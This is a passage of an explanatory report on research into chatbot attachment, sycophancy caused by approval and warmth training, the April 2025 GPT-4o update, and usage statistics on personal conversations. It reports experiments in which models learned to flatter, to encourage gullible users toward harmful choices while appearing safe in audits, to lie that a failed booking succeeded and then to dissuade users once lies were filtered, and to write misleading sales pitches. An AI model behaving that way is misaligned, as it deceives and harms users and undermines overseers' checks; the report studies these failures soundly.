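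The team that ran the trial had already analysed its effects on well-being in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The first version, in March 2025, attracted a lot of attention by reporting that participants were less lonely on average after the month, and that an expressive voice seemed to help, but that these benefits faded with heavy use. The revised version reports no significant effect of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes.

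Fang and colleagues found that ChatGPT responded with empathy in 47% of its text messages but only 29% of its messages in the neutral voice. If empathy from a chatbot strongly affected loneliness or dependence within a month, a difference in these outcomes between the text and neutral-voice groups should have been easier to find. Any fall in loneliness across the whole trial is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because there was no group that didn't use it.

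People who chose to use the chatbot for longer had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This finding is the one most often cited as evidence of harm, but the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. Their analysis allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them afterwards. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also spend her evenings talking to ChatGPT. Participants who trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend also reported more dependence, but either could have led to the other.

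Fang and colleagues' results look more reassuring than those of Kirk and colleagues, but Fang and colleagues tested a cheerful voice, while Kirk and colleagues tested a model that claimed to have feelings and to care about the user. Kirk and colleagues also had about twice as many participants, and the effects they found on attachment were small enough that Fang and colleagues could have missed them with 981 people. Neither trial found that a friendlier manner improved well-being.

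### Is it attachment or addiction?

Many researchers doubt that words such as "addiction" and "attachment" fit what these studies measure. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. According to Shen (2026), critics say there is too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or can no longer function normally.

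The review *Human-AI attachment* explains that in classical research on human relationships, a person seeks out an attachment figure for comfort when upset, suffers when they are apart, and gains the confidence to explore from that figure's support. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at parting and the wish to discuss problems with the model between sessions. They did not test whether the model made anyone more confident in the rest of their life, so their results show some signs of attachment but not all of them.

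The questionnaires are another weak point. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers adapt scales for social media or smartphone addiction or write their own, and that some of these may confuse emotional with practical dependence. An accountant who uses a chatbot to check spreadsheets might say she would struggle without it, and so score as dependent even though she has no emotional attachment to it. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026) describe the field as fragmented and ask for better scales and more experiments.

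The evidence for the stronger claims is limited. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated 16 of 22 empirical studies of dependence and related ideas as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. Yan did all the grading alone and does not present the review as reproducible, but it reaches the same conclusion as the others.

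These criticisms mostly concern surveys taken at one point in time, and the four-week trials avoid some of them. Because participants were randomly assigned, the friendly model probably did cause the extra sadness and the greater interest in AI companionship, but that doesn't make these effects symptoms of addiction. Kirk and colleagues think that displacement, in which chatbot use crowds out healthier activities, may describe the general population better.

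Their sample also can't rule out severe problems in a few people. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on Shen's research, which compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction and found people whose chatbot use was affecting their daily lives. The posts are not diagnoses, and their writers already think they have a problem, so the posts suggest that such cases exist but not how common they are.

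### Measures that would show harm

Frequent use is poor evidence of harm. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in managing distress. Affection for a chatbot isn't enough to show harm either. According to Harvard D3, Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions, distinguishes secure attachment, which can be beneficial, from dysfunctional attachment, which can cause anxiety when the companion responds inconsistently. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes looking for sustained distress or interference with daily life when a person can't adapt to changes in one particular AI relationship.

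Researchers can ask participants whether they have tried to cut down on chatbot use and failed, whether they are losing sleep or missing work, and whether they see their friends less than before. Surveys have asked users whether they still turn to friends and professionals, but a trial could compare the answers between randomly assigned groups and check some of them against sleep trackers or calendars.

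It would be easier to judge how much people want a chatbot if they could use it as much as they liked. After a month, researchers could offer to pay them to give it up for a week and record how much they asked for. If users of a friendly model asked for much more than users of a plain one, but enjoyed it no more and felt no better, this would be stronger evidence of wanting than a rating of sadness. Researchers could check again a month after access ended to see whether users had missed it for only a day or were still distressed.

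### Coaches and help desks

Kirk and colleagues limit their conclusions to general-purpose AI used for emotional support, rather than AI trained for therapy. Their participants had no particular problem to solve, and the model didn't take them through a programme. The lack of benefit is therefore consistent with the trials in which distressed people improved with a counselling app, but it suggests that friendliness alone didn't produce those improvements.

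The results probably apply more closely to a coach that people talk to every day. Half of the participants discussed policy rather than their feelings, so the effects were not limited to people seeking companionship. A coaching company should expect some of the initial enthusiasm for a chatty coach to fade within weeks, and should not treat that enthusiasm as a sign that clients are making progress. A little attachment could still be useful if it brings a client back to her running plan. But coaching is supposed to end, and attachment no longer serves a client who has reached her goal and keeps paying because she would be sad to say goodbye.

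Attachment matters less at a help desk, because most customers talk to it for a few minutes and may not return for months. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking in a single conversation had no effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. The gap between how engaging a model is and how helpful people find it also applies to help desks, because it was present from the first session. An assistant that customers open every day, such as one in a banking app, would be an exception, because its manner could gradually affect how attached they feel to it.

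## How training for approval and warmth changes a model

Kirk and colleagues steered a model towards friendliness and unintentionally made it more sycophantic too. Ordinary training can have similar side effects. Many developers train models on people's approval, which can teach the models to flatter. Some also train models to sound warm. In the main experiment on this, the warmer versions made more mistakes, especially when users were sad or had stated a false belief.

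There is good evidence that training on approval can increase flattery, though not for every question. Researchers still disagree about how much of the damage from warmth training comes from the warmth itself. Developers have no established method for making a model both warm and candid.

### Why approval can teach flattery

The argument that training for approval can make a model more likely to agree with users has three premises. First, raters judge an answer immediately, before anyone knows whether the advice worked. Second, other things being equal, they prefer answers that agree with the user. Third, training magnifies small preferences, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

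The first premise describes how companies usually collect ratings. A rater who compares two replies to a worker who wants to quit never learns whether the worker regretted quitting. The worker herself may press thumbs-up seconds after reading the reply, but the four-week trial of friendly models suggests that people's early enthusiasm poorly predicts what they will like later.

A numerical example illustrates the third premise. Suppose a model can give a flattering or a candid answer to a question about a quarrel, and raters prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. Preference training uses a second model, called a reward model, to predict raters' choices. It scores answers so that the gap between two scores reflects how often raters prefer one to the other. In the standard version, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds here are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the gap is ln 1.5, about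 0.41.

The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, but subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If training strikes the best possible balance between the two, the result is:

odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty)

With the penalty set at 0.5, the odds of a flattering answer grow by a factor of 2.25, so an answer the model gave half the time now appears 69% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 58 and the share reaches 98%, although raters prefer the flattering answer only 60% of the time.

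| Flattering answers before training | After, with a penalty of 0.5 | After, with a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 2% | 37% |

The same process can reduce flattery. If raters preferred the candid answer 60% of the time, flattery would fall from 50% to 31% with the larger penalty and to 2% with the smaller one. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, that raters prefer agreement.

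Training on approval can remove the flattery that raters notice while increasing the flattery they like. Suppose half of a model's answers are candid and the rest are split equally among ten flattering ones. Raters prefer the candid answer to the most gushing of these 99% of the time, but they prefer each of the other nine to the candid answer 60% of the time. After training with a penalty of 0.5, the gushing answer practically disappears, while the nine milder ones grow from 45% of all answers to 67%.

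### What raters and reward models prefer

The early evidence for the second premise comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers, which people had compared for Anthropic, by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

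Even a slight preference for flattery, such as 56%, would raise the share of flattering replies from 50% to 92% with a penalty of 0.1.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it messages in which a user stated a misconception, along with possible replies. It scored a well-written reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the reply that agreed, so the 95% figure partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. For the hardest misconceptions, however, the reward model still scored the reply that agreed above the explained correction 45% of the time.

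Optimizing for these scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Claude 2's training progressed, it gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Some sycophancy was present before training on these scores began, so training for approval can't be its only source.

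Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why training on human feedback increases flattery in some cases and not in others. They proved that when training pressure is weak, flattery increases if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. To measure how often this happens, they took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

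The reward model scored correction above agreement on most questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. After full approval training, a model was more sycophantic overall than it had been before.

More recently, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken from successive stages of training. Models trained only on general text rarely abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. When the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included fine-tuning on example conversations as well as preference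 training, so the comparison doesn't show that training for approval alone was responsible.

### Training on users' reactions

Companies have an incentive to train on their own users' reactions, which are free to collect and seem to show what customers want. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this produces more flattery than training on paid ratings does, because the person rating an answer is the one who holds the mistaken belief it addresses. They did not test this conjecture.

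In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, modelled on therapy, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave the chatbot a thumbs-up for encouraging them to give in. Before training, the model's advice was almost entirely safe, but within a few rounds it learned to give this encouragement.

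Not all users reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished them by their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. On average, only two in 100 randomly chosen conversations with such a model would involve a vulnerable user, so a company that checked that many might conclude that the model was safe.

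In another setting, similar to customer service, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This earned a good rating because the user would find out only later.

The safeguards only partly worked. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, but this barely reduced harmful advice in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This reduced harm in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at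 the destination.

Standard tests of sycophancy often showed no change after the harmful training. These tests use general questions, but the model had learned to behave badly only in certain conversations with certain people.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to reward harmful replies. The researchers admit that another of their settings, in which users had good experiences after taking risky advice, was unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harm, but it doesn't measure how many real users do so. A second family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters, produced similar results.

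Training a model to sell is another way of training it for approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to write sales pitches for electronics. Twenty simulated customers chose between two pitches for each product, and each model was trained on the winning pitches. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. After this training, one model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product information didn't mention the material.

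The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The table compares each trained model with its original version, so 50% would mean the two performed equally well.

| Model and method | Contests won against the original | Misleading pitches, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28%, 2.41% |
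| Llama, with customers' comments | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91%, 1.43% |
| Qwen, with customers' comments | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% |

The 14% rise in misleading pitches, from 2.28% to 2.60%, amounts to about three more among 1,024 products and could easily be due to chance. Qwen's misleading claims increased more, but its sales hardly rose, so the claims can't have been very effective. Real people preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This suggests that a model can learn to sell from simulated customers, but the evidence that it must learn to mislead them is much weaker.

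### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval training going wrong is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

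OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. It also included changes involving memory and newer training data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

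Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the users' approval and released the model.

The user trial could not have been an independent check, because it measured much the same thing that the new training had rewarded. If people like flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will also do well when the company asks them whether they like the model. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

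On the Sunday night after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when users' ratings were good.

OpenAI's explanation fits the argument about approval, but it is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, not an experiment. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version that left out the user ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still regards the ratings as useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

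### Making a model warmer

A developer can also make a model warmer without using ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in the warmth-training study described at the start, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They trained five models on chatbot replies rewritten to be warmer: two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small, Alibaba's Qwen and GPT-4o. They gave the original and warm versions the same questions from four tests with checkable answers.

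The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. After allowing for differences between the tests and models, the average increase was 7.4 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test.

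Many of the errors were polite evasions. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes a user who asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm one invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified documents supported the idea. On their project page, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a warm model that told a user it was fascinating how coughing could sometimes bring relief during a heart attack. This myth is dangerous because someone who believes it may delay calling an ambulance.

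The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as the user saying they felt sad or admired the model, and sometimes added a false belief about the answer.

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
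| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not reliably change the gap. The effect of sadness matters most for counselling, where many users are sad and some ask factual questions, such as whether they can safely stop taking a medicine. False beliefs are common in customer service too. If a customer writes "I think I have 60 days to return this" when the limit is 30, the chatbot may give a friendly confirmation.

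According to the paper's summary, error rates rose by 10 to 30 points. This range is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests with plain questions, so it presumably describes the worst-affected models and the messages that included emotions or false beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models mostly kept their general ability, scoring about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

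As the most important check, the researchers rewrote the same replies to be direct, concise and unemotional, and trained three of the larger models on these cold versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did not by itself make the larger models less accurate.

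A system prompt asking the same three models to be warm did less damage on average, but it still reduced accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs.

### How much of the damage comes from warmth?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that warm models should have been compared with a model trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. (This is a different team from the Shi and colleagues who compared human and AI listeners.) They rebuilt the collection on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm ones.

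On the three tests that the two studies scored similarly, which cover misconceptions, trivia and medicine, accuracy fell by an average of about 6.3 points after training on the original replies and about 5.9 points after training on warm replies. Warmth therefore added nothing to the average loss in these models. Shi and colleagues think the models got worse because the training conversations were unlike the test questions.

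This result is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which lost little or no accuracy after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. Model size may explain the difference. The three models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold had at least 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning may damage larger models less. The smallest Llama, which had no cold version, was also the only one to lose general knowledge. Shi and colleagues trained only small models and used nearly ten times as many conversations, so their training may have caused more general damage, which would make the effect of warmth harder to see.

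A cold style may also protect accuracy, because a model that learns to be direct and concise has less room to speculate. Comparing it with a warm model could therefore exaggerate the harm from warmth. Training on the original replies would have given a fairer comparison, but nobody in either study did this with the larger models.

Shi and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about flattery than about accuracy. On their sycophancy test, the three models resisted the user's view only about 4 to 6% of the time before any training, so the test could not have detected a large increase in sycophancy from warm training. Shi and colleagues also did not compare the warm and unchanged models on questions from sad users with false beliefs, where Ibrahim and colleagues found some of the largest gaps.

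Warmth therefore probably reduced accuracy in the larger models, but some of the loss in the smallest ones may have come from retraining itself. The 7.4-point average includes both groups of models.

Another objection is that the models tested, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. Newer models know more and may be less affected. The size of the effect in today's models is unknown, and a company's own model might lose more or less than 7 points. However, the effect appeared in models from four developers, in sizes from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, so it doesn't seem to be limited to one system.

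The training method was also simple. Large companies combine many kinds of training and can reward accuracy alongside tone, which might prevent the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that many smaller firms making companions and counselling apps are likely to use simple methods like theirs. The researchers also trained their models on everyday conversations, and a firm that used intimate or highly emotional ones might get worse results. But messages that combine sadness, a personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice. If so, the tests would overstate the risk.

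Good therapists are warm and still tell clients things they don't want to hear, a skill they learn through supervised practice with difficult conversations. The rewritten replies taught the models to sound warm but included few examples of warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may instead draw on the human writing they learned from earlier, in which friendly people often soften the truth. If so, adding examples of warm disagreement might fix the problem.

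### Training a model to be warm and candid

Shi and colleagues used warmth more selectively, matching the tone of each reply to the type of task. In the 4,803 examples they collected, replies were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where a user sought agreement with a mistaken view, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. They compared models trained on these examples with models trained on uniformly warm replies to the same messages.

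Both versions lost much less accuracy than models trained on the general conversations, which supports the idea that the choice of examples matters. Matching the tone also improved some of the behaviour it targeted. Llama became less sycophantic, though it still resisted the user's view only 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%. Qwen's score on a test of honesty rose from 31% to 51%, but the other two models' scores fell. Uniformly warm training made models sound more empathetic in 17 of 18 comparisons, so the selective method gave up some warmth for an uneven gain in candour.

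Assigning one tone to each subject is also too crude. A user who writes that she has spent hours on a sum and feels stupid needs a correct answer and some kindness in the same reply. A model can fail an upset user by being too cautious as well as by agreeing too readily. When the researchers added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes suggested a crisis service instead of answering.

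Another remedy, based on the proof by Shapira and colleagues, is to correct the reward. In the two-answer example, if developers subtracted 0.41 from the flattering answer's score, its share would stay at 50% after training. Shapira and colleagues show that, in theory, such a penalty prevents flattery from increasing while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. It would not reduce the flattery the model started with.

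To apply the penalty, developers need a program that recognises when an answer endorses a user's false belief. This is feasible when the belief is about the capital of France, but much harder when it is about a quarrel, because nobody involved in the training knows what the other person would say. A model might also learn to flatter in ways that the program does not detect, much as the booking model developed a new tactic when a filter removed its lies.

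Current models still have trouble combining warmth and candour. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in 500 simulated conversations. In each, another model played a user who sent five messages and adapted to the replies. For example, the user might be a frustrated team leader who insisted, without evidence, that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose, and who asked for help with a complaint.

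The researchers scored sycophancy and support separately. A model failed on sycophancy if it agreed that the delay was deliberate just because the user kept insisting. It failed on support if it ignored the user's frustration, exaggerated it or tried to make the decision for her. A reply that said "that sounds really frustrating, but a missed deadline doesn't show intent" would pass on both.

The models often gave in to the user but were rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first made them flatter less, but it also made most of them colder.

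The failure rates in this test are higher than ordinary users would experience. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy, and when they had two versions of a scenario, they preferred one that had already made a different model fail. A language model did the scoring. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the research they reviewed, and criticised the field for not testing whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

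Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that developers have no established way to remove sycophancy through training, and cite work in which even carefully filtered examples produced it. For now, Isley and colleagues' method for criticising Reddit posters may be more promising. The model first produces its assessment, then works out how to phrase it kindly. This needs no new training, but the researchers evaluated it by readers' opinions of the replies and did not test it on factual questions from people in distress.

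Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. A fair test would be to train three copies of a large current model on the same conversations, each with different replies: the original ones, warm ones, and warm ones in which therapists correct the user's mistakes. If the third model comforted sad users as well as the second and made no more errors than the first, the method would be worth adopting by companies.

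## What usage records and surveys show

Experiments can show that a model flatters users, or that people miss a friendly chatbot more than a cold one, but not how often this happens in ordinary life. Usage records and surveys help to answer that question. Company logs contain what people and chatbots wrote to each other, but not what the people did afterwards. Surveys can estimate who turns to chatbots for support, but not how it affects them. A counselling app can ask its users every few weeks how they feel, but without a control group its makers can't tell whether those who recovered would have done so without the app.

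Personal conversations are a small part of chatbot use, but ChatGPT has so many users that even rare kinds of conversation involve hundreds of thousands of people. Many people who seek support from chatbots also talk to friends and family. It is much harder to tell from these records whether the conversations help them.

### How much chatbot use is personal

Estimates of how often people ask chatbots for personal advice range from about 2% to 28% of conversations, mostly because companies count different things. The highest figure comes from OpenAI, which has a language model sort a million ChatGPT messages from adults by topic each month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that "practical guidance", the largest category since March 2025, made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026. This category includes tutoring, how-to questions,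 and health and fitness, so it greatly overstates how often people ask for personal advice. It also misses some personal conversations, because a request to soften a message to an estranged brother, for example, probably counts as writing.

OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships, feelings or personal reflection, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. They called this share "fairly small" and contrasted it with other research that had ranked therapy among the main uses of generative AI.

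Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a figure in between. The company randomly sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those 38,000, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Relationship advice therefore made up only about 0.7% of all conversations, so Anthropic's total is higher because its definition is broader, not because people talked more about feelings.

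The logs also leave some people out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers individually managed accounts and excludes company accounts, which makes personal use look more common than it is across all of ChatGPT. OpenAI also excludes people who have opted out of having their conversations used for training. If people with the most private problems opt out more often, the logs will miss some of the conversations most relevant to this report.

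Outside researchers can rarely check any of this, because conversations with chatbots are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is instead reading court documents to learn how people become attached to general-purpose assistants. Court cases contain unusual detail about how a relationship developed, but they over-represent conversations that ended badly.

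In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 68,000 messages from public collections and another 140,000 that 52 volunteers donated from their own chat histories. They looked for people treating a model as an all-knowing authority on subjective questions, such as whether a relationship was right for them. This became more common between 2023 and 2026, and was more common among younger users. The donated histories showed a similar trend, which makes it less likely that the increase came only from changes in who contributed to the public collections.

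The volunteers often didn't realize they used chatbots this way, and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis. Fifty-two volunteers are too few to represent the public, but the finding is a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much they rely on AI.

### How often Claude flatters people who ask for guidance

Anthropic also used a language model to check each guidance conversation for sycophancy. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some of the relationship conversations, it agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

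By these figures, about 1,100 relationship conversations were sycophantic, a third of all sycophantic conversations in the sample. The 9% average isn't directly comparable with the result of the *Science* study of flattery, in which models cleared 51% of Reddit posters of wrongdoing, because many people who ask Claude for guidance haven't done anything wrong.

Anthropic suggests that Claude gives in under pressure. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user objected to something it had said and in 9% of the others. Users also objected more often when discussing relationships (21%, against an average of 15% in other areas). But these extra objections explain very little of the difference in sycophancy between topics. If an objection raises the risk of sycophancy by 9 percentage points, six more objections per hundred conversations raise the average by only about half a point.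 The rest must have other causes, such as how one-sided the user's account is or how strongly the user hopes for a particular answer.

Anthropic used these patterns to invent relationship problems for training later models. It then tested the new models by having them continue the first part of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The company says it can't tell how much the new training contributed, because much else had changed between the two models. A Claude model also did the grading, and people checked only a small part of its work, so both the training and the test could have missed a kind of flattery that Claude doesn't recognise.

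Users' ratings are also an unreliable check. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes another Anthropic study, which examined 1.5 million conversations and found rare cases where Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. The people affected at first rated these conversations positively, much as early users had liked the flattering GPT-4o update.

### From a small percentage to a million people

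In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of emotional reliance, meaning a heightened attachment to the model that may come at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It also estimated that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

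These percentages are small, but TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. For 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week with signs of attachment, and the figure for psychosis or mania is 560,000. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions" who show either emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. These two groups total 2.4 million only if nobody belongs to both, and OpenAI says its categories overlap.

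The true numbers could also be very different, because even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose that only 0.05% of the 800 million users, or 400,000 people, are really attached in this sense. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else would flag 320,000 attached users and about 800,000 others. The company would report 1.12 million people, nearly three times the true number, and more than two-thirds of them would not be attached. A detector can also undercount, since it can't recognise attachment that a user never puts into words.

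Researchers also can't tell from a weekly figure how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of attachment every week, the yearly total is 1.2 million, and their problem is long-lasting. If different people do so each week, the total is about 62 million, and most cases are brief. Researchers could distinguish between these two possibilities by following the same accounts over time.

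OpenAI published these estimates when it announced a change to its default model, GPT-5, that was meant to improve such conversations. It estimated that replies to emotionally reliant users broke its guidelines about 80% less often than before. In a separate test on difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer unsuitable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which shows that professionals often differ on the best reply. OpenAI measured only the model's replies, so the results don't show whether users became less attached.

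### Who says they use chatbots for support

The shares are much higher in surveys than in the logs. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or similar help from it, as had almost half of the users in severe psychological distress. People in distress have more reason to look for help, so this doesn't suggest that AI caused their distress. A poll of American adults, including those who don't use AI, is cited in Boles (2026), *Chatbot attachment issues*. It found that 27% use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or social connection.

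Younger people may use chatbots this way at least as often. In a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, published in JAMA Network Open in November 2026, 34% said they had at some point used a chatbot for mental health support. An earlier national survey also included adolescents. MedBound Times' *1 in 5 U.S. Youths Use AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* reports that 19.2% of that survey's 1,009 respondents used chatbots for advice when they felt stressed, anxious, sad or angry, up from 13.1% a year before. That is about 8 million young people, most of whom had not told anyone. Some 3.5 million used chatbots this way at least once a month.

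The survey and log results are compatible because surveys count people and logs count conversations or messages. If 1.9% of conversations are about feelings and relationships, and they occur at random, someone who has had 20 conversations has a 32% chance of at least one (1 − 0.981²⁰). A minority of users probably account for most of these conversations, which lowers the chance for a typical user, but many people have had far more than 20 conversations, which raises it. A third of users can therefore have sought support at some point even though such conversations are a small part of their chatbot use.

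### Friends, professionals and chatbots

In the JAMA Network Open survey, young adults who had used chatbots for support were more likely than others to talk to friends and family. This seems to conflict with the month-long ChatGPT trial, in which people who discussed personal topics became less inclined to choose a human for those conversations.

Both can be true, because the survey compares different people, while the trial follows the same people over time. Suppose a talkative student confides in friends ten times a month and a more private student does so four times. The talkative student is also more likely to try a chatbot. If it replaces three of her conversations with friends, she still has seven, nearly twice as many as the private student. A survey would then show chatbot users confiding in friends more often, even though the chatbot had led her to do so less. The trial measured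 only preferences, so it is unclear whether chatbots replace any real conversations.

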